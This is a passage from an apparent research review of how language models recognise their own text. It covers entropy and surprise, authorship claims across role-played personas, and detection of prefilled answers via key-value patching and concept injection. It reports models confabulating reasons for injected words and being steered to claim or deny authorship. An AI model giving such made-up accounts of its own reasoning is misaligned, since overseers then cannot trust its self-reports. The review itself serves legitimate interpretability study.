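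But surprise alone cannot explain why a post-trained model is so certain when reading its own text. If tokens are on average exactly as surprising as expected, the formula with β = 0 keeps the entropy at its starting level, high or low. Something else has to lower the entropy first, and chat training is the obvious candidate. The surprise mechanism better explains why another model's less predictable text would then raise it.

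The negative intercept in chat is hard to interpret because the researchers measured it only just before the first token of the answer. A model may be unsure how to begin and much more certain once the first word is fixed, whoever chose that word. The intercept also can't stay the same throughout an answer. With the invented value of −0.4, five tokens of expected surprise would lower the entropy from 1 nat to 0.08.

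### Surprise in the model's activations

If the network uses surprise in this way, its activations should contain a record of it. To look for it, Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted tokens into bins by how surprising they were and averaged the activations within each bin at layer 21 of Llama's 80. The averages formed a curve ordered from least to most surprising. Sorting by output entropy, or by a running average of entropy, also gave an ordered curve.

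The researchers then steered along the surprise curve. For a bin b, they took the average activation c_b, subtracted the overall average c̄, and added half of the difference:

h′ = h + 0.5(c_b − c̄)

They did this across layers 0 to 39, with ten contexts for each level of starting entropy. Steering toward low-surprise bins lowered the output entropy, and steering toward high-surprise bins raised it. This worked with curves from both the base model and the chat model, and the change in entropy roughly equaled the difference in surprise between the bins, in nats. The steering changed the model's certainty without changing the tokens in its context.

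The model's activations contain accurate information about its output entropy, but steering along the curve for output entropy itself barely changed that entropy. The researchers steered toward each of 20 bins whose entropies ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats. If the model used this representation to set its uncertainty, moving to a bin 0.5 nats higher should raise the output entropy by about 0.5 nats. Over the whole range, the output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the researchers edited fewer layers here (4 to 20), although they used a larger multiplier of 1.5.

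This result is compatible with the entropy steering in the companion paper, where G. could make the same model claim or deny writing almost every summary. There, G. measured authorship claims instead of output entropy, and used a direction that tracks how uncertain the model will be one token later. About 90% of that direction's effect remained when G. kept only the part that overlaps with a running average of entropy over the preceding text. A direction can therefore strongly affect a model's answers about authorship even if a closely related one has little effect on the model's certainty.

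Asvin G. and Lindsey do not know how the network converts surprise into uncertainty. One possible part of the mechanism is the "entropy neuron" described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Such a neuron lengthens the residual stream in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. The network rescales the stream before making its prediction, so the added length shrinks the stream's other components and spreads the probabilities more evenly. Whether entropy neurons respond to surprise is an open question.

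### Is certainty about one's own samples trivial?

Having generated the earlier tokens in a text does not by itself make a model more certain about the next one. A model tends to sample tokens it considers likely, which lowers its surprise at the tokens that appear but not necessarily its entropy, which is its uncertainty before it sees each token. Suppose a model predicts coin tosses and gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Its entropy before each toss is 0.69 nats, whether the earlier tosses in its context came from its own samples or from a real coin.

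Some base models have higher average surprise on their own writing than on human writing. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs. A model's average surprise on its own samples equals its entropy, and this was higher than the models' average surprise on the human originals. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap grew with length at a similar rate in large and small models. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported that entropy rises as a model writes, for GPT-2 and an older type of network.

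Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. The model occasionally samples an odd token, which puts it in an unfamiliar context and makes the next odd token more likely. Post-training had the opposite effect, lowering entropy on the models' own text, but it also made human text less predictable to them, and the largest models ended up too certain. A model's certainty on its own text therefore comes from post-training and doesn't follow automatically from sampling.

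Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls as a model writes, even in base models, which appears to conflict with the results above. Their sampling method probably explains the difference. At each step they discarded the least likely tokens, which together made up about 10% of the probability. This removes the odd tokens that cause errors to accumulate, much as a low temperature does. When they replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, entropy jumped and then fell again as the model continued, in both base and chat models. We would expect this if entropy follows recent surprise.

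A better version of the objection accepts that the effect is real but denies that it is recognition. Post-training makes a model confident in the kinds of contexts it was trained on. The model's own answers keep it in such contexts, while another model's answers put it in less familiar ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the base model already has continuations it is confident in, and that post-training mainly steers it toward them. To test this, they let the base model Llama-3-70B write, but had a small chat model supply one word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's entropy then fell quickly. The base model therefore became more certain while continuing text that was not entirely its own.

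Familiarity could also account for the OLMo-3 results. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had an advantage on its own text only in the assistant's turn, which is where that training took place. Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that familiarity contributes, and they report that entropy was lowest when a model read text it had written as the default Assistant and somewhat higher when it had written and read the text as another character.

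### Why this is not yet a representation of "mine"

Low entropy isn't enough to represent "mine", because it doesn't distinguish a model's own text from other text that is just as predictable. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, denies writing passages it has memorized, even though they are just as predictable. G. found that the model also stops claiming its own summaries if they were sampled at a temperature of 2.5 or more, which fills them with unlikely words. In that case, the model's answer depends on how the text reads, not on who generated it.

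The comparisons between models also don't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of authorship. Each model presumably found its own answers less surprising than the other models' answers, which could fully explain its lower entropy. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's own passages with passages from another model that it finds equally predictable. If entropy were still lower on its own passages, the model would have to be using something besides surprise. If the gap disappeared, there would be no need to assume that the model detects authorship.

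A model can react to surprising text without being able to say what caused the surprise. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in the answers of 19 open-weight models with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", as the models wrote. In all 19 models, average entropy over the eight tokens after each replacement was higher than in an untouched answer, by 0.16 to 0.92 nats. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. One model wrote "Rowboat" because of the replacement and then apologized for its own mistake.

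The size of the internal reaction also did not predict whether a model would comment on the odd word. Entropy rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the word in only 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% after a much smaller rise. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, which probably contributed to the higher entropy. Any competent reader would be surprised by "canoe" in place of "the", so the experiment measures a reaction to strange text more than to text written by someone else. Reacting to surprise is evidently not enough to produce the authorship gap, because the smallest model, with about 2 billion parameters, reacted too, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found no advantage for a model's own text at that size.

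The same paper by Asvin G. and Lindsey contains a better candidate for a signal of authorship. On web text, the chat model's curves for surprise and entropy mostly pointed in similar directions to the base model's, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities measured. On the chat model's own answers, the similarities ranged from −0.06 to −0.38. To check whether chat formatting caused this difference, the researchers kept the model and format fixed and replaced the assistant's turns with text from a small Qwen model. The directions for the model's own text and for the Qwen text were still almost at right angles.

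This suggests that the model represents surprise differently depending on whether it is reading its own answers. But the Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters, and its text probably also differed from Llama's in quality and style. The directions could also be unstable, since a model's own answers contain few surprising tokens to calculate them from. Comparing two batches of Llama's own answers would show how much the directions vary by chance. Replacing the assistant's turns with text from an equally capable model would reduce the difference in quality.

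Even if the difference held up in both tests, it might not affect the model's reports about authorship. According to Asvin G. and Lindsey, the model's reports of inserted text rely on a different mechanism.

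## Authorship judgments when the model plays another character

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct normally answers as the Assistant, but a system prompt can make it write as a pirate or a dragon. The question "Did you write this?" is then ambiguous. If "you" means the network, the model should answer yes for any text it generated, in any voice, but if "you" means the character, the model should answer no as the pirate for text it wrote as the dragon.

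### Who claims whose text

G. prompted the model to play one of 23 characters, ranging from a librarian to Shakespeare, and showed it summaries it had written while playing 22 characters. As in Ackerman and Panickssery's work on the self-authorship vector, the model said whether it or someone else had written each text. The results form a matrix with a row for each judging character and a column for each writing character. Each cell shows how often the model, playing the judging character, said it had written the writing character's summaries.

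When the model plays the dragon, it claims to have written 97% of the pirate's summaries, but when it plays the pirate, it claims only 30% of the dragon's. If the model judged only by how similar the two characters' texts are, the two rates should be about equal. These two rates alone can't rule out that the dragon is more willing to claim texts in general. But the same network wrote all the summaries, so the pirate's denials make sense only if "me" refers to something narrower than the network.

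In the earlier results, the model judged authorship as the Assistant. It claimed its base model's summaries with about the same average probability as its own (0.85 to 0.88), and denied writing human and memorized text. It was similarly confident about off-policy summaries from the instruct model.

The Assistant claims the base model's text, but it claims fewer of its own network's summaries the less the character writing them resembles the Assistant, so its judgments don't track which model generated the text. It seems to claim whatever the Assistant could plausibly have written. That isn't quite the same as claiming text in a chatty style, since a short news summary leaves little room for one. The base model probably writes similar summaries because post-training started from its weights.

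G. also found that the model can recognize famous human authors from a few snippets, and that this ability shares several features with self-recognition, including the layers and token positions at which the answer appears. The model may therefore recognize its own writing the same way it recognizes any familiar author's, which would not require a record of having produced the text.

### Distance from the Assistant

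G. used persona vectors to measure how much a character differs from the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe these vectors in *Where is the Mind?* as directions in the residual stream that represent personality traits. Moving the activations along one of these directions changes how the model behaves in almost any context.

The same approach works for whole characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles and averaged the activations over each role's answers. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the model's default answers:

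Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the other roles

The default Assistant lies near one end of the main direction along which the roles differ. Steering the models away from that end makes them more likely to give themselves a human name or an invented past.

In G.'s experiment, the farther a character's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant identified that character's summaries as its own (r = −0.88). This result is more consistent with a judgment about which character wrote the text than about which network did. But characters unlike the Assistant also write text unlike the Assistant's, so the correlation doesn't show that the model's judgments depend on this distance.

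### The entropy gap

G.'s second measure compares how two characters read the same text. Let H_e(g) be the model's average uncertainty per token when it plays character e and reads text written as character g. For the Assistant, A, the *entropy gap* is

ΔH = H_A(g) − H_g(g)

The gap is large when a text is much harder to predict for the Assistant than for the character who wrote it. It correlated at −0.81 with the Assistant's claims. With only 22 characters, this is too close to −0.88 to show which measure predicts the claims better.

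The earlier finding was that a model's predictions are more certain when it reads its own text than when it reads another model's. The new correlation links this certainty to explicit claims of authorship. It also uses a comparison between characters rather than the Assistant's uncertainty alone, because a difficult text can make every character uncertain. The comparison separates that difficulty from a mismatch between reader and writer.

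The obvious way to extend the formula to other judges is to replace the Assistant with the judging character:

compared with the writer: H_e(g) − H_g(g)

For distinctive judges such as the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare, this does not predict the claims. A different comparison works better:

compared with the Assistant: H_e(g) − H_A(g)

So when the model plays the dragon and judges the pirate's text, its answer depends on whether the text is easier to predict as the dragon than as the Assistant. How easy the text is to predict as the pirate matters less.

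If a character's text is sampled from its own predictions, no other character can find that text less surprising on average. Asvin G. and Lindsey observed a similar pattern for entropy across eight characters, with the lowest values where reader and writer matched. The first formula, which compares the judge's surprise with the true writer's, should therefore usually predict that a judge will not claim another character's text, but the dragon claims nearly all of the pirate's summaries. The formula could still have ranked the texts correctly if the dragon had claimed those with the smallest difference in surprise, but the ranking failed for distinctive judges.

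### An implicit likelihood-ratio test

G. proposes, as speculation, that the model performs something like a statistical test. A *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the same evidence is under two hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are that the active character wrote the text and that the Assistant did. With q_e and q_A as the probabilities the two characters give to each token x, the logarithm of the ratio is

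log L = Σ [log q_e(x) − log q_A(x)]

This equals the Assistant's total surprise minus the judge's. If both authors seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the judge wrote the text is L / (1 + L).

The example below uses invented surprise values, in nats per token, for two summaries of 35 tokens each.

| | Dragon judges pirate's text | Pirate judges dragon's text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's surprise | 1.10 | 1.22 |
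| Assistant's surprise | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Writer's surprise | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| log L against the Assistant | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| Probability of "me" | 97% | 33% |
| log L against the writer | −10.5 | −14.7 |
| Probability of "me" | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The dragon predicts the pirate's text better than the Assistant does by 0.1 nats per token, which over 35 tokens adds up to strong evidence for the dragon over the Assistant as the writer. The pirate predicts the dragon's text slightly worse than the Assistant does, so it usually denies writing it. Comparing each character with the true writer instead of the Assistant would reject both claims of authorship. The asymmetry in the matrix can therefore arise even if both characters apply the same rule.

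Why would the Assistant be the alternative? G.'s explanation is that a system prompt shifts the model's activations away from the Assistant's by some amount δ:

h_e ≈ h_A + δ_e

When the model is prompted to play a dragon, removing the shift from the Assistant to the dragon would recover the Assistant. The model cannot recover a pirate character in the same way, because the dragon prompt does not supply the shift from the Assistant to the pirate.

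This equation is weak evidence by itself because any character can serve as the starting point. For example, the dragon's activations also equal the pirate's plus some difference. G. also tried many other characters in the Assistant's place and none worked as a common reference, which is better evidence.

The account can't explain the Assistant's own judgments in the same way, because comparing the Assistant with itself gives every text a ratio of 1. For that row, G. therefore uses the gap between the Assistant and the writer, although the proposed mechanism gives the model no access to the writer. This could still work if all characters are about equally certain when reading their own text, because the gap would then mostly reflect the Assistant's uncertainty, which the model can compute. G. also tried the base model as a reference for Assistant-like judges, but it ranked only between 11th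 and 19th among the candidates.

### How strong is the evidence?

In another experiment, G. asked the model, "What do you think about when you look at the stars at night?" and had it answer as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The model then read each answer under either the original prompt or a generic prompt describing it as a helpful assistant. Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high under the generic prompt, but the difference had narrowed by token 80.

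G. interprets this as the model gradually changing its belief about which character is speaking. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar Bayesian framework for the effects of prompts and steering in general. But any model that adapts to style as it reads would show some narrowing. G. also plotted a running average from the first token onward, so a very surprising opening would raise the early values, and its effect would fade as the average covered more text. The experiment shows that the model adapts to a character's voice, but not that it calculates a likelihood ratio to decide who wrote something.

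The main evidence for the test is correlational and comes from one model. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual claims was only 0.47, so the predictions explained about 22% of the variation. Steering along an entropy direction could make the Assistant claim or deny writing nearly every summary, but no single direction that G. measured inside the network had a correlation above about 0.6 with the Assistant's claims without steering. G. suspects that several partly redundant signals contribute.

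Varying the length of the text would be a simple way to test whether the judge uses a likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio adds up evidence over tokens, so if the average advantage per token stays the same, the judge should become more confident as the text gets longer. A judge that only formed an overall impression of style might not. To test the role of the Assistant directly, researchers could edit the part of the dragon's activations that resembles the Assistant and see whether the dragon's claims change as the account predicts.

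The fixed starting point may also depend on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) calculated the Assistant Axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent calculations of each axis agreed at 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A starting point that works for English summaries might work less well in Swahili.

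Models may also differ in how distinctively they treat the Assistant compared with other personas, which the essay *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* calls privilege. In the essay's trials, two models continued the user's side of a conversation. Qwen 3 32B could carry on as a human user, while Gemma 4 31B often repeated one word endlessly or slipped into the Assistant's voice. The trials were informal, but they suggest that G.'s matrix could look quite different for another model.

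### What characters keep from the Assistant

If a character is a modified Assistant, some of the Assistant should remain in the activations while the model plays that character. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for these remains with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list:

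h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that direction. At any token, nearly all the strengths are zero. A feature is a direction together with its strength. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as dogs or a formal tone, so the method can break a character down into parts instead of measuring only its overall distance from the Assistant.

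Danilov and colleagues studied Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, in three settings. The model answered emotional messages as the Assistant, answered similar messages as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), or wrote stories about other characters. The researchers examined features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I" in three of the model's 34 layers. They kept features that were common, differed between the settings and persisted across rewordings of the prompts.

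The researchers then steered each feature in both directions and had a language model describe the effects, which they checked by hand. Fifteen features made other speakers more like the Assistant. Some added a habit, such as comforting the user or offering help, and others made the speaker describe itself as an AI. None of the random directions they tested had such effects.

The table shows how often these features were active on average. The Gemma row covers the habit features, and the Llama row, from a repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also includes the identity features.

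| Model | Assistant | Role-played characters | Story characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 81.8% | 56.6% | at most 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.2% | 56.4% | at most 0.1% |

The feature for comforting the user was active in at least 99.5% of Gemma's answers, whether it spoke as the Assistant or as any of the four characters. A feature for being a language model developed by Google was active in 11% to 68% of answers, depending on the character. Evidently, Gemma can to some extent represent that it is an AI while it replies as a dog.

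The assistant tag can't explain the contrast with stories, because the model also writes stories in the assistant's turn. A simpler explanation is that a role-played character talks to the user, while a story character usually doesn't. Stories may therefore lack the features for comforting the user or offering help. The two settings also used different characters, so testing Poppy in both role-play and a story would show more clearly whether role-play itself preserves the Assistant's features.

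Role-play and stories share what Danilov and colleagues call *Immersive Simulation Mode*, which is mostly absent when the model answers as the Assistant. One of the mode's features was active in 4.3% of Gemma's answers as the Assistant, 45% as the English teacher, at least 97.5% as the other three characters, and in all of the stories. Suppressing this feature made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray someone. Strong emotions from the user could also activate the mode without any request for role-play, immediately in Gemma and gradually over several turns in Llama.

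The characters also become more distinct deeper in the network. In Gemma, the number of selected features that the Assistant and all four characters share falls from 24 at layer 9 to 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. G. found that the first 20 to 30 of Llama-3.1-70B's 80 layers matter most for self-recognition, roughly the same relative depth at which Gemma's characters share the most features. This makes it more plausible that the Assistant is available for comparison in those layers. But Danilov and colleagues didn't ask their models about authorship, and shared features don't show that a model calculates how the Assistant would have predicted a text.

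The Assistant also influences the choices of characters the model plays. *ANIMASK* (2026) places these characters in simulated stories and compares each of their choices with what the model would do without the persona. The model's default dispositions persist under every persona, and how well a character describes itself in an interview doesn't predict how far the persona changes its choices. A model that convincingly says it is a pirate may therefore still choose much as the Assistant would, so its claims about authorship are a poor guide to how much of the Assistant remains.

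## How a model detects text inserted into its own answer

When a model judges whether it wrote a finished summary, it has little evidence except how the text reads. It may have another clue when the text is in its own turn of a conversation. Before an answer begins, the model has processed the question and computed what it would probably write, and traces of that computation remain available later. The model could therefore compare the answer with those traces and deny having written an answer that doesn't fit.

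### Getting a model to accept an inserted word

Jack Lindsey tested this idea on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In each trial, Lindsey asked a model to name the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." Lindsey filled in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

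A model could reach this reply in two ways. It could work out again from the sentence what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it made the first time. To see whether earlier predictions matter, Lindsey changed the model's activations and left the text alone. The change used a vector for the inserted word:

v_bread = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h over 100 other words

Here h is the activation at the last token before the model's answer about the word. Lindsey added multiples of this vector at the tokens of the sentence that precedes the inserted answer, then asked the same question. Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to call the word an accident. It also made up reasons for having chosen the word, though in the "bread" example it noticed that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it.

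Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random sentence-word pairs, adding the vector at several layers and strengths. The matching concept reduced denials more than an unrelated concept did, so the effect depended on which concept was added. Adding the vector at the follow-up question instead of at the sentence had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the answer.

The experiment covered nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and variants that Anthropic had trained to refuse less. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest reductions, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Lindsey charts the reductions for each model and doesn't give a single success rate. The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a concept injected into its activations. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report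 Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open-weight models. On average, the models claimed 25.3% of prefilled answers as intended. The Qwen models distinguished prefilled answers from their own only when the content was harmful.

In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for naming injected concepts, about two-thirds of the way through, had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, and suggests that attention heads around the earlier layer check whether an answer is consistent with the model's previous prediction. Nobody has identified those heads in this task.

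After the injection, the model claims a word it never chose. Its reply therefore depends on whether the word agrees with its earlier activations, not on where the word came from. Those activations may not amount to an intention. Lindsey obtained the vector from requests to talk about bread, so adding it might make the model process the sentence as if it were related to bread. "Bread" would then seem a natural answer even if the model had never planned to give it. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with the wrong topic.

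### Choosing a topic before the first word

The second half of *From Simulation to Enaction* applies the same idea to longer answers, where the model plans a topic instead of a single word. Asvin G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens, but one leaves the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other specifies it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). The other seven specified topics were hockey, mercury, sculpture, AI, Genghis Khan, Socrates and the telephone.

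Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open prompt from a post-trained model and its base model. In all eight domains, the post-trained model picked its most common topic more often than the base model did and named fewer different topics overall. They call the spread over possible topics *semantic entropy* and conclude that post-trained models settle on a topic before producing their first token.

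A narrow range of topics does not show when the model makes its choice, since it could pick the same food nearly every time but only when it reaches the word. But earlier research makes early planning plausible. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that Claude can choose the rhyme at the end of a line of verse before writing the words that lead up to it.

If a post-trained model already represents a topic before it starts answering, an opening about something else should disrupt its predictions. To test this, the researchers inserted "Haggis is", the first words of the model's own answer to the haggis prompt, at the start of its answers to both the haggis prompt and the open food prompt. They did the same in the other domains and measured output entropy over tokens 6 to 300 of the continuations. In every domain, the post-trained model's entropy was higher when the opening followed the open prompt. The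 base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a food narrows the range of likely continuations.

The difference must come from how the inserted words fit the prompt. Their style and source can't explain it, because the words were the same after both prompts and the model had written them itself.

### Keys and values

Asvin G. and Lindsey then edited the keys and values of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to find out whether it can report such a mismatch and where it stores the information it would need.

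In each attention layer, a transformer computes three vectors for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, which determines how much weight each of them receives. It then adds up their values in these proportions. With q, k and v for the three vectors and d for the length of a key, the output at token i is

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

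The sums run over the tokens up to i. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a *key-value cache* and reuses them for every new token.

Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, so later tokens get information about the user's question only through the cache. If an experimenter overwrites the cache entries for the question, the model continues as though the user had asked something else, even though the visible text is the same. The entries for the answer still reflect the original question, because the model computed them before the change. Replacing activations from one run with those from another is called *patching*.

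### Changing the verdict after the answer

The researchers told the model there was a 50% chance they had written, or "prefilled", the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the question, examine its answer for signs of prefilling, and end with the verdict "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED". The instructions suggested looking for unnatural phrasing and abrupt changes of style, but did not mention the topic.

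In the food example, the patch replaced the keys and values of "Think of a food…" with those of "Describe haggis…". The table shows the intended effect.

| Start of the answer | Keys and values at the user's tokens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A food the model chose freely | Open question | Not prefilled (correct) |
| A food the model chose freely | Haggis question | Prefilled (false alarm) |
| "Haggis is", inserted | Open question | Prefilled (correct) |
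| "Haggis is", inserted | Haggis question | Not prefilled (missed) |

Patching from at least one of several starting points created a false alarm in each of the eight domains. Patching from the first token of the answer did so in five.

For the opposite effect, they used only the five domains in which short prefills of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Without the patch, the model gave "PREFILLED" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in these domains. With it, the probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. Because the researchers selected domains where detection worked, the unpatched probabilities don't show how often the model notices prefills in general.

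The patch worked even when the researchers applied it only after the model had finished its answer and was starting to analyze it, which left all the activations for the answer itself unchanged. The model apparently compares the answer with the information at the user's tokens only when it gives a verdict. If it had detected a mismatch while producing the answer and reported it later, such a late patch should have had little effect.

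The model's own explanations give a different impression. In an unpatched example about colors, it answered "PREFILLED" and gave the reason that the first sentence of its answer was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The instructions had told it to look for such signs, so it might have mentioned tone even if the verdict depended on something else.

### Intention or question?

Asvin G. and Lindsey take these results as evidence that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens and compares the answer with it. But the patch replaces the model's information about what the user asked as well as its intention. If the model has written about pizza and the patch makes the question look like a request to describe haggis, any careful reader would find the answer odd, whether or not they had written it. Likewise, an answer about haggis would seem normal to any careful reader if the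 question looked like a request for haggis.

The unpatched trials are better evidence of an intention. Haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food", yet the model flagged it. The model must therefore have had some expectation about which food it would have named. It might have stored that expectation before answering, or worked it out again from the question when judging the answer.

A cleaner experiment would patch between two prompts that both leave the topic open but lead the model to different choices, such as two wordings of the food question that yield pizza and sushi. The user's request would be the same in both runs, and only the model's plan would differ. If the patch changed the verdict, the stored information would have to include the plan.

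Even a stored plan would be a narrow basis for judging authorship. An inserted opening about the model's favorite food would match the plan and might go undetected. The model can also deny writing words it has generated itself, since it wrote "Haggis is" in reply to the other prompt. The denial is correct in context, because the model did not generate those words in this conversation, but it is based on the topic. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether the model detects a prefill that keeps to the planned topic and differs only in wording or quality.

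Equally capable models that wrote none of the text would be a useful comparison here, as with Zhu and colleagues' edited stories, because they might also treat haggis as an unusual choice of food.

### Does the verdict depend on surprise?

Surprise helps determine how certain Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is about the next token. The late patch suggests that its explicit verdicts work differently, since the verdict can change while every activation in the answer stays the same. But the model might still use its representation of surprise at the end, by attending to the question again, computing how surprising the answer is, and basing its verdict on that.

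To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey divided the effect of the patch into two parts. At every layer, they computed the attention output once with the original keys and values and once with the patched ones. They then split the difference:

Δ = o_patched − o_original = PΔ + (Δ − PΔ)

P projects onto the subspace that contains the model's directions for surprise and entropy, so PΔ is the part of the change that lies along those directions. Adding only PΔ to the original output did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest of the change produced the full effect. The researchers conclude that the information that changes the verdict lies entirely outside those directions.

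This is good evidence that the patch doesn't work by directly making the answer look more or less surprising, but surprise could still play a role. The model presumably reads a topic from the user's tokens, and a topic such as "haggis" has no reason to lie along a direction for surprise. The mismatch arises only when the model combines this topic with the answer. The experiment didn't prevent later parts of the network, which process the attention output, from writing the result of this comparison along the surprise directions. Removing those directions from the whole residual stream while the model forms its verdict would test this possibility.

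### Perplexity and the self-authorship vector

The separation between implicit and explicit recognition could resolve an older disagreement. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri traced much of self-preference to perplexity, because judge models favor text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it, and their own text usually is. Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity hardly predicted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's explicit claims of authorship, which they could control with the self-authorship vector. Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that both findings may be right, because perplexity is closely related to output entropy, which reflects implicit recognition, while explicit claims depend on a different mechanism.

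This remains a conjecture. Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't look for the self-authorship vector in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so they can't say whether the model's verdict on a prefill depends on it. They also didn't measure self-preference. A judge's rating is as explicit as a claim of authorship, and their experiments give no reason why perplexity should affect only one of them.

The tasks also differ. Ackerman and Panickssery's model judged complete texts without having just answered a question in its own turn, so it had no recent plan to compare them with. The mechanism that detects a prefill about haggis may therefore be largely unrelated to the one that recognizes a news summary as the model's own.

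G.'s entropy steering of the same 70-billion-parameter model changed the model's explicit claims. Such steering may simply override the usual process, but if it doesn't, "explicit recognition" probably covers several mechanisms, only some of which are independent of surprise.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Comparing text with an earlier plan seems to require access to the plan's content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, give reason to doubt that models have such access. In Lindsey's other experiment, a model must notice and name an injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald repeated it with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows the highest rates at any layer, among responses coherent enough to score.

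| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, which had none. But when the models named the wrong concept, it had little relation to the injected one. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of these cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

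Two experiments on Qwen suggest that the model detects the injection first and identifies the concept later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came later, after up to 43 words on average. By then, the continued injection may simply have pushed the model into talking about the concept. The researchers conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it was.

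Some of the reports may not reflect detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength where its answers to the two questions differed, it answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. *Introspection or entropy?*, which covers 14 open-weight models, traces such shifts toward "yes" to how confident a model was in its yes-or-no answer before the injection. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the Llama model that Lederman and Mahowald used. Lederman and Mahowald's results depended strongly on the prompt and on the layer and strength of the injection, so differences in setup could explain the conflict.

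In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored close to chance when classifying whether someone had changed its activations, its prompt or nothing. When the only options were an activation change and no change, it also reported activation changes after ordinary prompts that told it to be obsessed with a topic. A general sensitivity to odd input would explain both results. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied the same model, so its judgments about prefilled text could rely on the same sensitivity.

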